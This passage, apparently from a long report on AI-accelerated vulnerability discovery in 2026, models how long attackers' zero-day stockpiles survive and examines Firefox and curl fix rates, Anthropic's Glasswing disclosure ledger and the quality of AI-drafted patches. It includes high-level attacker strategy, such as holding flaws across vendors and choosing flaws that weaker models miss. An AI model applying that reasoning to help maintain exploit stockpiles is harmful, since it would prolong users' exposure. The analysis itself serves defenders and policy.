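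Under this formula, with L at 6.9 years, a quarter of flaws become public within 2.0 years and a quarter last more than 9.6 years. RAND's figures were 1.5 and 9.5 years, so a constant chance of becoming public fits the old data fairly well, although the real flaws became public somewhat faster at first.

Suppose AI multiplies the search effort by 20 and the chance of rediscovery rises in proportion. The average life then falls from 6.9 years to 6.9/20 years, or about four months. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a mathematical model of flaws and repairs, also treats AI as a multiplier on the discovery rate.

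| | RAND-era search | Twenty times the search |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of one flaw | 6.9 years | about 4 months |
| Chance that one flaw is secret after a year | 87% | 5.5% |
| Chance that at least one of 30 is secret after a year | almost 100% | 82% |
| Chance that at least one of 30 is secret after two years | almost 100% | 9% |

The 82% comes from treating the 30 flaws as independent. Each has a 94.5% chance of becoming public within the year, so the chance that all of them do is 0.945 to the 30th power, or about 18%.

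A stock of flaws therefore lasts longer than a single flaw, but not in proportion to its size. The last of 30 flaws survives for about 16 months on average, roughly four times as long as a single flaw. Another 30 flaws would add less than three months to that average. An attacker who wants to keep access for years has to find new flaws, however large the original stock.

The surviving flaw may also be in a product the attacker doesn't want to target. If the 30 flaws are split evenly across ten products, three in each, the attacker has only about a 16% chance of still having one for any particular product after a year. Ablon advises people who hold exploits to keep a few for each software package, and to rely on a specific flaw only for short-term plans.

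Nobody has measured the factor of 20. *SoK* counts 10,326 people and organisations credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. If search effort had grown only as much as the number of finders, by a factor of 2.6, the average life would be about 2.7 years and a flaw would have a 69% chance of lasting a year. But each finder can now search far more code than before. The result also depends on the starting figure. With RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year in place of the 6.9-year average life, a flaw would have a 31% chance of surviving a year of twentyfold search.

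The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Defenders increasingly search a whole program at once and fix the flaws they find as a batch. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in one month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 findings in one email. Of these, 41 were real problems, though the project judged only five to be vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says he thinks someone else would probably have found them if curl had not asked for the scan.

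In the extreme case, one sweep either removes all 30 of the attacker's flaws or misses them all. The chance of keeping at least one after a year is then the same as for a single flaw, 5.5% instead of 82%. The average number left is about 1.7 either way, but in the extreme case the attacker usually has none left and occasionally has all 30.

Real sweeps miss some flaws, so an attacker who holds a stock of them is well protected. If a sweep has a 96% chance of finding each flaw, which is Microsoft's figure for the weaker of its two components, an attacker with 30 flaws still has a 71% chance of keeping at least one. The sweep would have to find about 98% of flaws to have an even chance of finding all 30.

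An attacker can reduce the risk from sweeps by holding flaws in products from different makers. This works less well if the makers all start using the same new AI model in the same month, though they would then all be likely to overlook the flaws it can't detect.

### Flaws that only one party can find

The calculation assumes that anyone who searches long enough will find every flaw. An attacker with a better model than everyone else might know of flaws that no amount of searching with weaker models would reveal. If three of the 30 were like that, the attacker would still have those three after one year or five years of twentyfold search.

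In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), David and Gervais took six flaws linked to Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, and asked three other models to find them. Each model received the file containing the flaw and had three attempts at each one. Only six of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw, and three of the six flaws were never found.

That result probably overstates Mythos's lead. Each stage of an attempt had a 15-minute limit, while Anthropic describes a much larger search with many workers and repeated attempts. The paper also calls one of the three models Claude Opus 4.7 but gives an identifier dated May 2025, which suggests an older version.

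A larger test had a different result. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had found with AI. They gave the models the relevant files, and the best model found 65 flaws in four runs. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, all ten together found 84. Nine of the 11 they all missed were in C programs, where understanding a flaw often means following data through many parts of the code. The researchers work for AISLE, and the models may have seen the published flaws in training.

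The two tests' results are compatible if many models can find most flaws but few or none can find the rest. David and Gervais used cases that Anthropic had chosen to publicise, or that closely matched its descriptions, while Simecek and colleagues used a broader set of flaws that one company had found. An attacker who wants a flaw to last would look for the kind that all ten models missed.

Chance also affects which flaws each party finds. In *HoF-Bench*, only 38% of the flaws a model found turned up in all four of its runs. Two parties using the same model can therefore find different flaws, and a defender has to repeat the search to be reasonably sure of finding the attacker's. Google runs its models over Chrome several times for this reason. Using several models also helps. One run of each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four runs of the best model.

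Curl's history supports both sides. A Mythos scan in May 2026 found one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity. Other AI tools had already led to 200 or 300 fixes, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better. In September, however, Anthropic's scanning service found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, a memory-safety mistake in the code for HTTP/2, a web protocol. The Mythos scan had covered that code and reported no memory-safety flaws. If the mistake was already there in May, the scan missed it, and so did everyone else who was searching curl and reporting what they found.

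If an attacker's advantage comes from the model alone, it should end when other people get a similar model. *SoK* finds that this has taken months, not years. Defenders could then find many of the attacker's flaws at about the same time. But Tarreau, who has used these tools to find bugs, says that the user's skill matters a lot and luck matters even more. A flaw that an expert found by steering a model somewhere unusual might stay secret long after everyone has that model.

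## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

An attacker who loses one flaw can look for another. To end the attacker's advantage, defenders have to remove the flaws that attackers already hold and make new ones hard to find.

Some of the best public evidence on whether flaws are running out comes from Firefox and curl, which people have searched very thoroughly. AI has helped defenders remove flaws from both programs much faster than before. But by November 2026 the supply had not clearly begun to run out in either one, and programmers were still adding new flaws.

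### Sparse or dense

Security experts disagreed about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense long before these tools existed. Bruce Schneier raised the question in a 2014 article for *The Atlantic*, and the security researcher Dan Geer took it up that year in his talk *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*. Removing one flaw is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes almost no difference if it has 6,000, because an attacker can easily find another. Geer proposed that the US government buy up flaws at high prices and publish them, which would be worthwhile only if flaws were sparse.

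Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others. If so, defenders could remove most of the easy ones without ever running out of hard ones to fix. Unskilled attackers would then find few flaws, but very skilled attackers might be barely affected.

Whether defenders can realistically clear 6,000 flaws also depends on how fast they work. If programmers added no more, a team that fixed 20 a month would need 25 years. At 423 a month, the rate Mozilla reached with Firefox in April 2026, it would take 14 months.

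Eric Rescorla doubted that finding flaws reduces their number by a useful amount. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), he looked at public records of flaws in several operating systems. If the supply were shrinking, people should have found fewer flaws over time, but he could not rule out that the rate of discovery was constant. Publishing a flaw also exposes everyone who hasn't installed the fix, so he questioned whether looking for flaws did more good than harm.

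However, improving tools can keep finding flaws at the same rate while the supply shrinks. For the same reason, the surge in flaws found in 2026 doesn't show that software has become worse. Better tools can find many more flaws in a program than were found the year before, even if the program now has fewer.

*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, did find a slow decline in reports of old flaws. It covered seven and a half years of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% were already in the code when the period began, and the median lifetime of these old flaws was at least 2.6 years. A better tool should use them up sooner, but it would not stop programmers from adding new ones, which made up the other 38%.

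In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk used almost 300 open-source programs to measure how quickly the returns from searching for flaws diminish. With a given fuzzer, twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. But each additional new flaw found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed. If each one doubles that number, ten more flaws require about a thousand times as many machines.

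This helps defenders when the attacker has the same tool. Once defenders have run it for long enough and fixed what it found, the attacker would need a far larger budget to find much more. A better tool removes this protection, because whoever gets it first can easily find flaws that were too hard to find before. Böhme and Falk tested only fuzzers, so the exact rate may not apply to language models that read the code.

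### A stock that refills

Faster fixing reduces the number of flaws in a program but doesn't bring it to zero, because programmers keep adding new ones. If they add *a* flaws each year and defenders remove the remaining flaws at a rate of *r* per year, a flaw lasts 1/*r* years on average. The number of flaws then settles at *a*/*r*, where defenders remove as many as programmers add.

If programmers add 60 flaws a year and *r* is 0.1, a flaw lasts ten years on average and the program has 600 of them. If better tools raise *r* to 2, a flaw lasts six months on average and the number eventually falls to 30.

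| Time since *r* rose from 0.1 to 2 | Flaws left | Removed in the past year | Average age of flaws now being found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 60 | 10 years |
| 1 year | 107 | 553 | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 40 | 127 | 3.6 years |
| 3 years | 31 | 69 | 1.1 years |
| Long run | 30 | 60 | 6 months |

In the first year, defenders remove about nine times as many flaws as before. The number removed each year then falls back to 60, because in the long run defenders can't remove more flaws than programmers add. Defenders could therefore be fixing 60 flaws a year with either 600 remaining or 30. The flaws' ages are more informative, because they fall from ten years to six months.

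An attacker can still find some of the remaining flaws. Suppose the attacker searches independently and finds each flaw at a rate of 2 per year. If defenders remove each flaw at a rate of 0.1 per year, the attacker holds about 571 of the 600. If defenders also work at a rate of 2, the attacker holds about 15 of the 30. That is 97% fewer, but 15 zero-days in one program are still plenty. As defenders remove those 15, the attacker finds others in newly written code.

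The result is worse for defenders if some flaws are harder to find. Suppose the new tools miss five of the 60 flaws that programmers add each year, and defenders still remove flaws of that kind at the old rate of 0.1. The program then settles at about 78 flaws, 50 of them hard to find. An attacker whose tools can find those has a lasting supply, even though defenders have removed most of the flaws they know how to look for.

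Faulty patches matter far less than whether anyone searches for flaws at all. If one patch in five introduces a new flaw, the program settles at 37.5 flaws instead of 30. But the maker of a little-known program like Packhorse may never run an AI search, and its 600 flaws would then remain while attackers' tools improve.

### Firefox after the April sweep

In 2025 Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in Firefox each month, for a total of 258. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to Willison (2026), who reproduces Mozilla's chart.

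Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the April total. Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos, other AI models, and other methods such as fuzzing. Those other methods found about 37 flaws, more than Mozilla fixed from all sources in any month of 2025.

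One of the flaws in Firefox, in code for transforming documents, was 20 years old. Another, in code for labelling groups of form fields, was 15 years old. Fuzzing and expert review had missed both.

Mozilla had already used Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find 22 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 148. Mythos then found more than ten times as many. Part of the increase came from a system Mozilla had built, which ran many searches in parallel, each on a particular file, and tested whether the suspected flaws were real. Still, Mythos found hundreds of flaws in a program that Mozilla had just searched with the previous model.

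Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can eventually find every flaw. Until recently, skilled people could find flaws that machines missed. This favoured attackers, because an attacker could spend months looking for a single flaw while Mozilla had to protect the whole browser. Mozilla now says that the AI model Mythos can find every category of flaw that people can. Mozilla has also seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

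Mozilla concludes from this that future models won't uncover entirely new kinds of flaw that people can't understand. Firefox's programmers divided the browser into parts so that people could reason about whether each part is correct. The browser's complexity is therefore limited, and Mozilla says "the defects are finite".

If AI writes more of a program, the code could become too complicated for people to understand, and its flaws could become harder to find at least as fast as search tools improve. Mozilla therefore adds the condition, in a footnote, that people must still be able to understand the code, especially in critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

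The argument supports the claim that Firefox has a limited number of old flaws, but it doesn't show that Mozilla can remove new ones before attackers find them. The number of flaws in the calculation is also finite, yet it stays at about 30. The comparison with human experts also can't rule out flaws that neither people nor Mythos has found.

Mozilla said it had not found all the old flaws by May. It was mostly searching parts of the code that people or automated signals had picked out. It planned to start scanning each change as programmers submitted it, which would reduce the number of new flaws that reach users. In the calculation, catching half of the new flaws before release would cut the long-run number from 30 to 15.

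If Firefox were running out of flaws, the number of fixes should have fallen after April. The summer figures don't show whether it did, because Mozilla grouped most of the bugs it found itself into bundles and gave each bundle a single CVE number. In Firefox 150, three bundles contained 316 bugs. Mozilla (2026) listed 40 CVE entries for Firefox 152 in June, including three bundles of unstated size. Its July advisory had 63 entries and its August advisory had 58, again including a few bundles.

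The entries outside the bundles are still useful because most of them came from outsiders. There were 37 in June's release, 60 in July's and 54 in August's, compared with 41 outside reports in all of April. Outsiders kept finding flaws after Mozilla's large sweep, although many more of them were probably searching by then.

By October the figures were easier to compare because Mozilla was publishing a separate advisory for every bug, according to its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Firefox 159 fixed another 167 two weeks later, according to Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

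Firefox 160 fixed 99 flaws in November, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜 (*Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026). An update a week later fixed two more (窓の杜, *「Firefox 160.0.1」が公開*, 2026). Firefox 161, released on 24 November, fixed 110, according to the Russian open-source news site OpenNET (*Релиз Firefox 161*, 2026).

| Period | Security fixes in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
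| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| October 2026 | at least 244 |
| November 2026 | at least 211 |

The last two figures are minimums because they leave out small updates that Mozilla released on 20 October and 3 November. They also count CVE numbers, while the earlier figures count bugs. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warns that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since software makers don't have to assign numbers to flaws they find themselves. In September, Mozilla also began releasing new versions every two weeks, so the number of fixes per release could fall without the number per month falling.

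October's total was therefore roughly half of April's, but still about ten times the 2025 monthly average. The calculation predicts a peak followed by a decline when defenders start using up an old stock of flaws. But if the fixes in 2025 roughly matched the number of new flaws, the total should eventually fall back to about 20 a month, and it is still far above that. Either many old flaws remain, or programmers add new ones much faster than the 2025 figures suggest.

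The flaws had not become noticeably less serious either. Of the 271 that Mythos found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 66% high, 30% moderate and 4% low. For Firefox 159, Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 108 high, 52 moderate and seven low, or 65%, 31% and 4%. If Mozilla were running out of serious flaws first, the share rated high should have fallen.

Mozilla gives many memory-safety flaws a high rating without building an exploit, so the rating doesn't mean that an attacker can take over the browser with that flaw alone. Attackers usually need to combine several flaws to get past Firefox's other defences, which makes a shrinking supply more damaging to them. For example, an attacker with a 50% chance of holding a usable flaw in each of two layers has only a 25% chance of holding both, if the two are independent.

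Newer models also keep finding more flaws. In November, more than six months after the Mythos sweep, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mythos may have missed most of these, or programmers may have introduced most of them since April. In the second case, Mozilla may be closer to clearing the older flaws than the total suggests. Telling which happened would require knowing the age of each flaw.

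### The age of curl's flaws

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposes using the age of reported flaws to test whether the supply is running out. The curl project records how long each vulnerability was in the code before someone reported it. If tools can find nearly everything, they should soon use up the old flaws and find only recent mistakes, so the average age of newly reported flaws should fall towards zero. Stenberg also expects the rate of ordinary bug fixes to drop.

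By April 2026, neither had happened. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but noted that data from one project is weak evidence.

The test probably came too early to show a decline, even if the tools were working very well. The average age of finds stays high at first because defenders are still removing old flaws. In the calculation, three months after the removal rate rises twentyfold, the average age has fallen only from 10 years to 9.9. After a year it is still more than eight years.

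Stenberg's graph responds even more slowly, because it shows the average age of all the vulnerabilities curl has recorded. The April release added eight, bringing the total to 188. Even if all eight mistakes had only just entered the code, the average would have fallen by only about 4%. The average age of the latest 20 or 30 finds would show a change sooner.

Stenberg's other sign, the rate of bug fixes, also depends on how much work the maintainers do. The project merged 5.8 fixes a day before April's release, 4.7 before June's and 4.3 before September's, which could mean the program was running out of bugs. But the rate rose to about nine a day in November, when Anthropic's scanning service sent the project dozens of findings.

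Curl's later posts give the number of vulnerabilities in each release. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced the largest batch, which the project fixed on 14 October.

| Curl release | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 (April) | 49 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 8.21.0 (June) | 56 | 18 | 9.6 |
| 8.22.0 (September) | 70 | 9 | 3.9 |
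| 8.23.0 (October) | 42 | 22 | 15.7 |

The low September figure and the high October figure are probably connected. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and researchers may have held theirs back until August. Pairing the releases removes much of this effect. The April and June releases together fixed 26 flaws in 105 days of development, or 7.4 per 30 days. The September and October releases fixed 31 in 112 days, or 8.3 per 30 days, so the rate rose slightly.

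In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but he says the project had confirmed 81 by late November. The company AISLE accounts for at least 35 of the curl vulnerabilities published over roughly the past year. A few well-equipped searchers can therefore change the count considerably, regardless of how the number of flaws in the code is changing.

Few of curl's flaws are serious. Of the 22 in October's release, one was rated high severity, the first since 2023, and the rest were less serious. The project rated all five vulnerabilities from Anthropic's November scan as low severity, including one that the scanning service had rated medium.

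This could mean that curl is running out of serious flaws while minor ones remain plentiful. Stenberg describes an almost infinite number of ways to combine curl's options, many of which nobody would use in practice. AI models keep trying these combinations and reporting each odd result as a vulnerability. Such reports may never run out, but few would help an attacker.

To limit the work this flood of reports creates, curl's maintainers have raised the standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, so some problems that counted in April no longer count in November. The number of published vulnerabilities could therefore fall without any change in the code. The number of high-severity flaws should be less affected, but it is too small to show a trend.

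Stenberg wrote in October that he saw no end to the reports and did not expect them to decrease within the next several months. Someone had suggested to him in the spring that AI search might level off within a few years, as fuzzing did. Such a plateau would fit Böhme and Falk's result only if the models stopped improving.

### New flaws in AI-written code

The number of flaws left in the long run also depends on how many new ones programmers add, and AI now writes code in addition to searching it for flaws. In early 2026, Schneier described AI-written software as generally full of vulnerabilities, which suggests that AI could add flaws faster. Early experiments gave less clear results, and they tested models that are now out of date.

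*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, tested the programming assistant GitHub Copilot on tasks in which certain security mistakes are common. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable. Veracode, a company that sells code-checking tools, tested more than 100 models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. The models introduced a flaw in 45% of the tasks, and newer and larger models did no better. But both studies used tasks in which mistakes are likely, and neither measured how often human programmers would make the same ones.

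For *Lost at C* (2022), Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 student programmers to write a shopping-list program in C, half of them with an AI assistant. The students with the assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The study used one small program, so it is weak evidence about mistakes that involve many parts of a large one.

Even if AI makes fewer mistakes per line than people do, it can add more flaws by writing more lines. Suppose a program used to gain 60 flaws a year. AI triples the amount of new code but halves the number of flaws per line, so the program now gains 90 a year. If an AI search catches 60% of these before release, 36 a year reach users. If defenders take an average of six months to remove each released flaw, the program would settle at 18 flaws with the search and 45 without it.

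The same AI progress can therefore increase or reduce the supply of flaws. Mozilla has the staff to search for flaws in every change, but a small company might use AI only to write code faster. That company's software would then have more flaws for attackers to exploit, even as Firefox became harder to break into.

AI also makes it cheap to produce new versions of existing programs. In November, Stenberg described a rewrite of curl in Rust by AI agents, reportedly for $8,600. The agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. Rewriting in Rust can prevent many memory-safety flaws, but logic mistakes can carry over. During those weeks, curl's own programmers made over 200 bug fixes, including fixes for a few vulnerabilities. The Rust version lacks these fixes unless someone adds them separately.

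## From a report to a fix

An attacker's exploit keeps working until the maker releases a patch, even if someone else soon finds the same flaw. After an AI model finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, check whether it is already known, judge how serious it is, tell the maintainers, and write, test and release a fix. AI has made it much faster to find flaws and draft fixes, but most of the other steps still depend on people, who were falling behind in 2026.

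### The Glasswing ledger

Anthropic's ledger for Project Glasswing is the best public record of the delay between a report and a fix, but it covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a German AI news site, points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and patch in their own products.

Coopersmith (2026) relayed the company's totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* adds the number of candidates at that time and the number the ledger marked as fixed. The September figures come from Garrity's later review, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and from Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

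| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, by the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Withdrawn | – | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | – | 2 | 1,654 |

The September total of 2,298 consists of 202 fixed findings and 2,096 others that Anthropic had reported. For November, Poireault gives 217 fixed findings and 4,866 others reported. These add up to 5,083, four fewer than Anthropic's own count.

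In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calls the trend damning because Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. The count of fixes on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over roughly the same period. According to KIberblick, the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger lists only 217 of the dashboard's 629 fixed flaws as "fixed".

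The higher figure is probably more accurate. Garrity's own search of public records found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and a CVE usually comes out with a patch. A delay in updating the ledger may also explain some of the gap, since Anthropic withholds a finding's details for some weeks after the fix.

By May, maintainers had fixed 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. That share rose to 18% in September, then fell to 12% in November after a large batch of new reports. The model produced 37,966 candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws counted before anyone checked them. Dividing the fixes by that total would make maintainers look slower than they are, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

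Between 22 May and 2 November, the models produced about 91 new candidates a day. Anthropic reported about 21 a day, and maintainers released about three fixes a day. Findings therefore pile up first at Anthropic and then with the maintainers.

### Confirming and rating the findings

Software can confirm many memory-safety flaws by running the program and checking whether it crashes. People still have to decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether the result would matter. Six outside security firms do this for Anthropic. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, or 17% of the candidates, and judged 94.2% of them to be real vulnerabilities.

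That rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of Anthropic's reports to maintainers had come through this review. Some of the other confirmed findings may be duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

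In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings to projects that sign up, without human review. By November, 63% of the reports that maintainers had received from Anthropic had not gone through the outside firms. Maintainers get these reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

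Curl's 45 findings from this service still needed a lot of checking. Besides the five real vulnerabilities, they included 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that weren't bugs and one that had the problem backwards. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in 2026. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

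Other companies' tools have had similar results. In June an engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week searching curl for flaws. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, this produced 22 issues, and the curl project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability.

Duplicates also take up maintainers' time. Anthropic sent many of them to maintainers, who had to notice for themselves that two reports described one bug. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The jump from two to more than 1,600 duplicates is therefore evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic. VulnCheck treats it as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but the dashboard counts flaws that the project already knew about as "withdrawn", along with retracted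 findings.

Claude also rates flaws as more serious than the maintainers do. Among findings rated by both in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. Part of the gap may come from selection. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so a flaw Claude overrated is more likely to reach a maintainer than one it underrated. Maintainers' ratings aren't a perfect standard either, since overloaded projects such as curl have become stricter about what counts.

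Inflated severity ratings can delay the most important fixes. Suppose a small project can handle 20 reports a month but receives 30, three of them about serious flaws. After a year it has 120 reports waiting, which is six months' work. If the ratings are reliable, the maintainers can fix the three serious flaws each month as they arrive, and only minor ones wait. If 27 of the 30 are rated high or critical, the maintainers can't tell from the ratings which three are urgent, and a serious flaw may wait six months.

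### Curl's workload and its month off

In 2025 curl received three or four security reports a week, and someone usually replied within an hour. Its security team had seven maintainers (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Assessing a report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people.

In October 2026 the project received about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If two people spend half a day on each report, each day's reports take ten person-days, not counting the time to write fixes. The team of seven could not keep up even if they all worked on nothing else.

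Curl had already tried refusing vulnerability reports. It accepted none in July 2026, and its HackerOne page told researchers to come back in August. Curl issues its own CVE numbers, and organisations that do so must reply within 72 hours to reports of some critical flaws. The body that oversees curl's CVE work could have stepped in, but nobody needed it to. One person emailed a report to Stenberg, who ignored it.

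The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Stenberg says the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while. Several other open-source projects took similar breaks. The pause didn't affect existing customers with support contracts. No new company bought a contract to get help during July, which he takes to mean that commercial users weren't worried.

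The pause could have given an attacker who already knew of a curl flaw up to a month longer to use it. Stenberg wrote that he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything, but that he would be surprised if they had. His confidence is reasonable for most curl flaws, which are minor, but a serious one would have been a bigger risk.

When a serious report arrived after the pause, the project moved its next release forward from the end of October to the 14th. An overloaded team can still fix a flaw quickly if it recognises the flaw as urgent, so the flaws most useful to attackers stay open for less time than the total backlog implies.

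KIberblick runs its own, much smaller AI search. It has sent 15 projects a total of 120 findings, each with a demonstration that the maintainers could reproduce, and says that 80% now have fixes, compared with 12% for Glasswing. Those projects may have been easier to work with, but a gap this large suggests that small numbers of checked reports get better results.

### Companies with staff to spare

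Mozilla fixed all 271 of Mythos's findings in one Firefox release. It had its own security engineers, its own system for checking the findings and direct access to the model. Most projects in Anthropic's ledger have less of all three.

Other large companies have also released far more patches than before. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly update for July 2026, a record at the time. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Oracle, a business software company, moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web. That change can cut two months from the wait for a fix when a flaw is reported just after a quarterly release.

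These totals include only the flaws a company has fixed. Companies rarely publish how many known flaws remain unfixed. Patching faster also carries a risk, because a hurried patch can cause outages on the machines that install it.

Reported flaws are therefore most likely to be fixed in products from companies that can hire people to fix them. An attacker who knows of a flaw in Windows or Firefox should expect it to be patched soon after the company learns of it. A flaw in a small library that one volunteer maintains in their spare time may stay open for months after it is reported. Large companies build such libraries into their own products, so they can still depend on an unpaid volunteer for a fix.

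The load may be starting to ease in some places. In November Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

### Patches written by AI

AI could reduce the maintainers' work if it could also write the fixes. But in the AI Cyber Challenge study, about 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. The two agents that wrote them ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current models probably do better.

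Some patches closed one route to the flaw but left another open. For instance, one agent tried to secure a program that reads XML documents but omitted one critical setting. Other patches removed the flaw but created a new problem. One added a command that made part of the program unreachable, and another deleted the line that released memory after use, so the program would slowly use more and more memory. Correctly patching one flaw in Wireshark, a program that decodes network traffic, required knowing how it handles a communication standard for industrial cameras, and the agents didn't know this.

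The finalists' complete systems varied widely in how accurately they patched bugs. *SoK* reports that 84% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches were correct and 79% of Trail of Bits', but only 32% of Theori's and 23% of those from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. The two low figures come mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Shellphish got every submitted patch right, partly because it filtered them strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. The more accurate systems also commonly tested each patch against several triggering inputs.

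More recent evidence from curl suggests that AI-drafted patches are useful but rarely finished. Many of the findings in November's batch came with a suggested patch. Stenberg writes that a few were almost exactly what the project needed, but that more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The patch for the finding that had the problem backwards would have introduced the reported flaw into correct code. Thirteen days after the email arrived, the maintainers had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs it reported.

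Outsiders also send curl finished changes made with AI's help. The number of these rose steeply in the autumn, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the code they submit. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one. Suppose the fix for Packhorse checked the length of a file's name when the file came through the website, but not when it came by email. Everyone who installed the patch would believe they were safe, while attackers could study it to learn where to look. Researchers already use AI models to search curl's fixes for such gaps, and attackers can do the same. So even if a model writes a patch in a minute, a maintainer has good reason to spend a day reviewing it.

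### Unfixed flaws that attackers may not know about

As of November, Anthropic knew of no fix for about 4,500 of the flaws it had reported. Most of the details were still private, so attackers could not necessarily use all 4,500.

Until Anthropic notifies the maintainers, the public ledger shows only a date and a hash for each finding. A hash is a code computed from the finding's details. Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they produce the same hash. The ledger also shows a severity rating after the maintainers are notified, and it shows the program's name only when the disclosure period ends. Before then, a reader can learn that a serious flaw exists somewhere among more than 600 projects, which is little help in finding it.

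The flaw was in the program before Anthropic's model found it, so a finding that sits in a queue leaves users about as exposed as they were before the search. They miss out on the protection of a quick fix, and that loss grows as attackers get better tools. Maintainers had patched some of the flaws before hearing about them from Anthropic, so other people are clearly finding some of the same ones.

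In June Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidate bugs at its pace so far. He asked how many of them attackers would find and use first, which nobody knows because attackers have no reason to announce what they find. The collection is also a risk, because anyone who stole the unpublished details would gain thousands of zero-days.

### Disclosure deadlines

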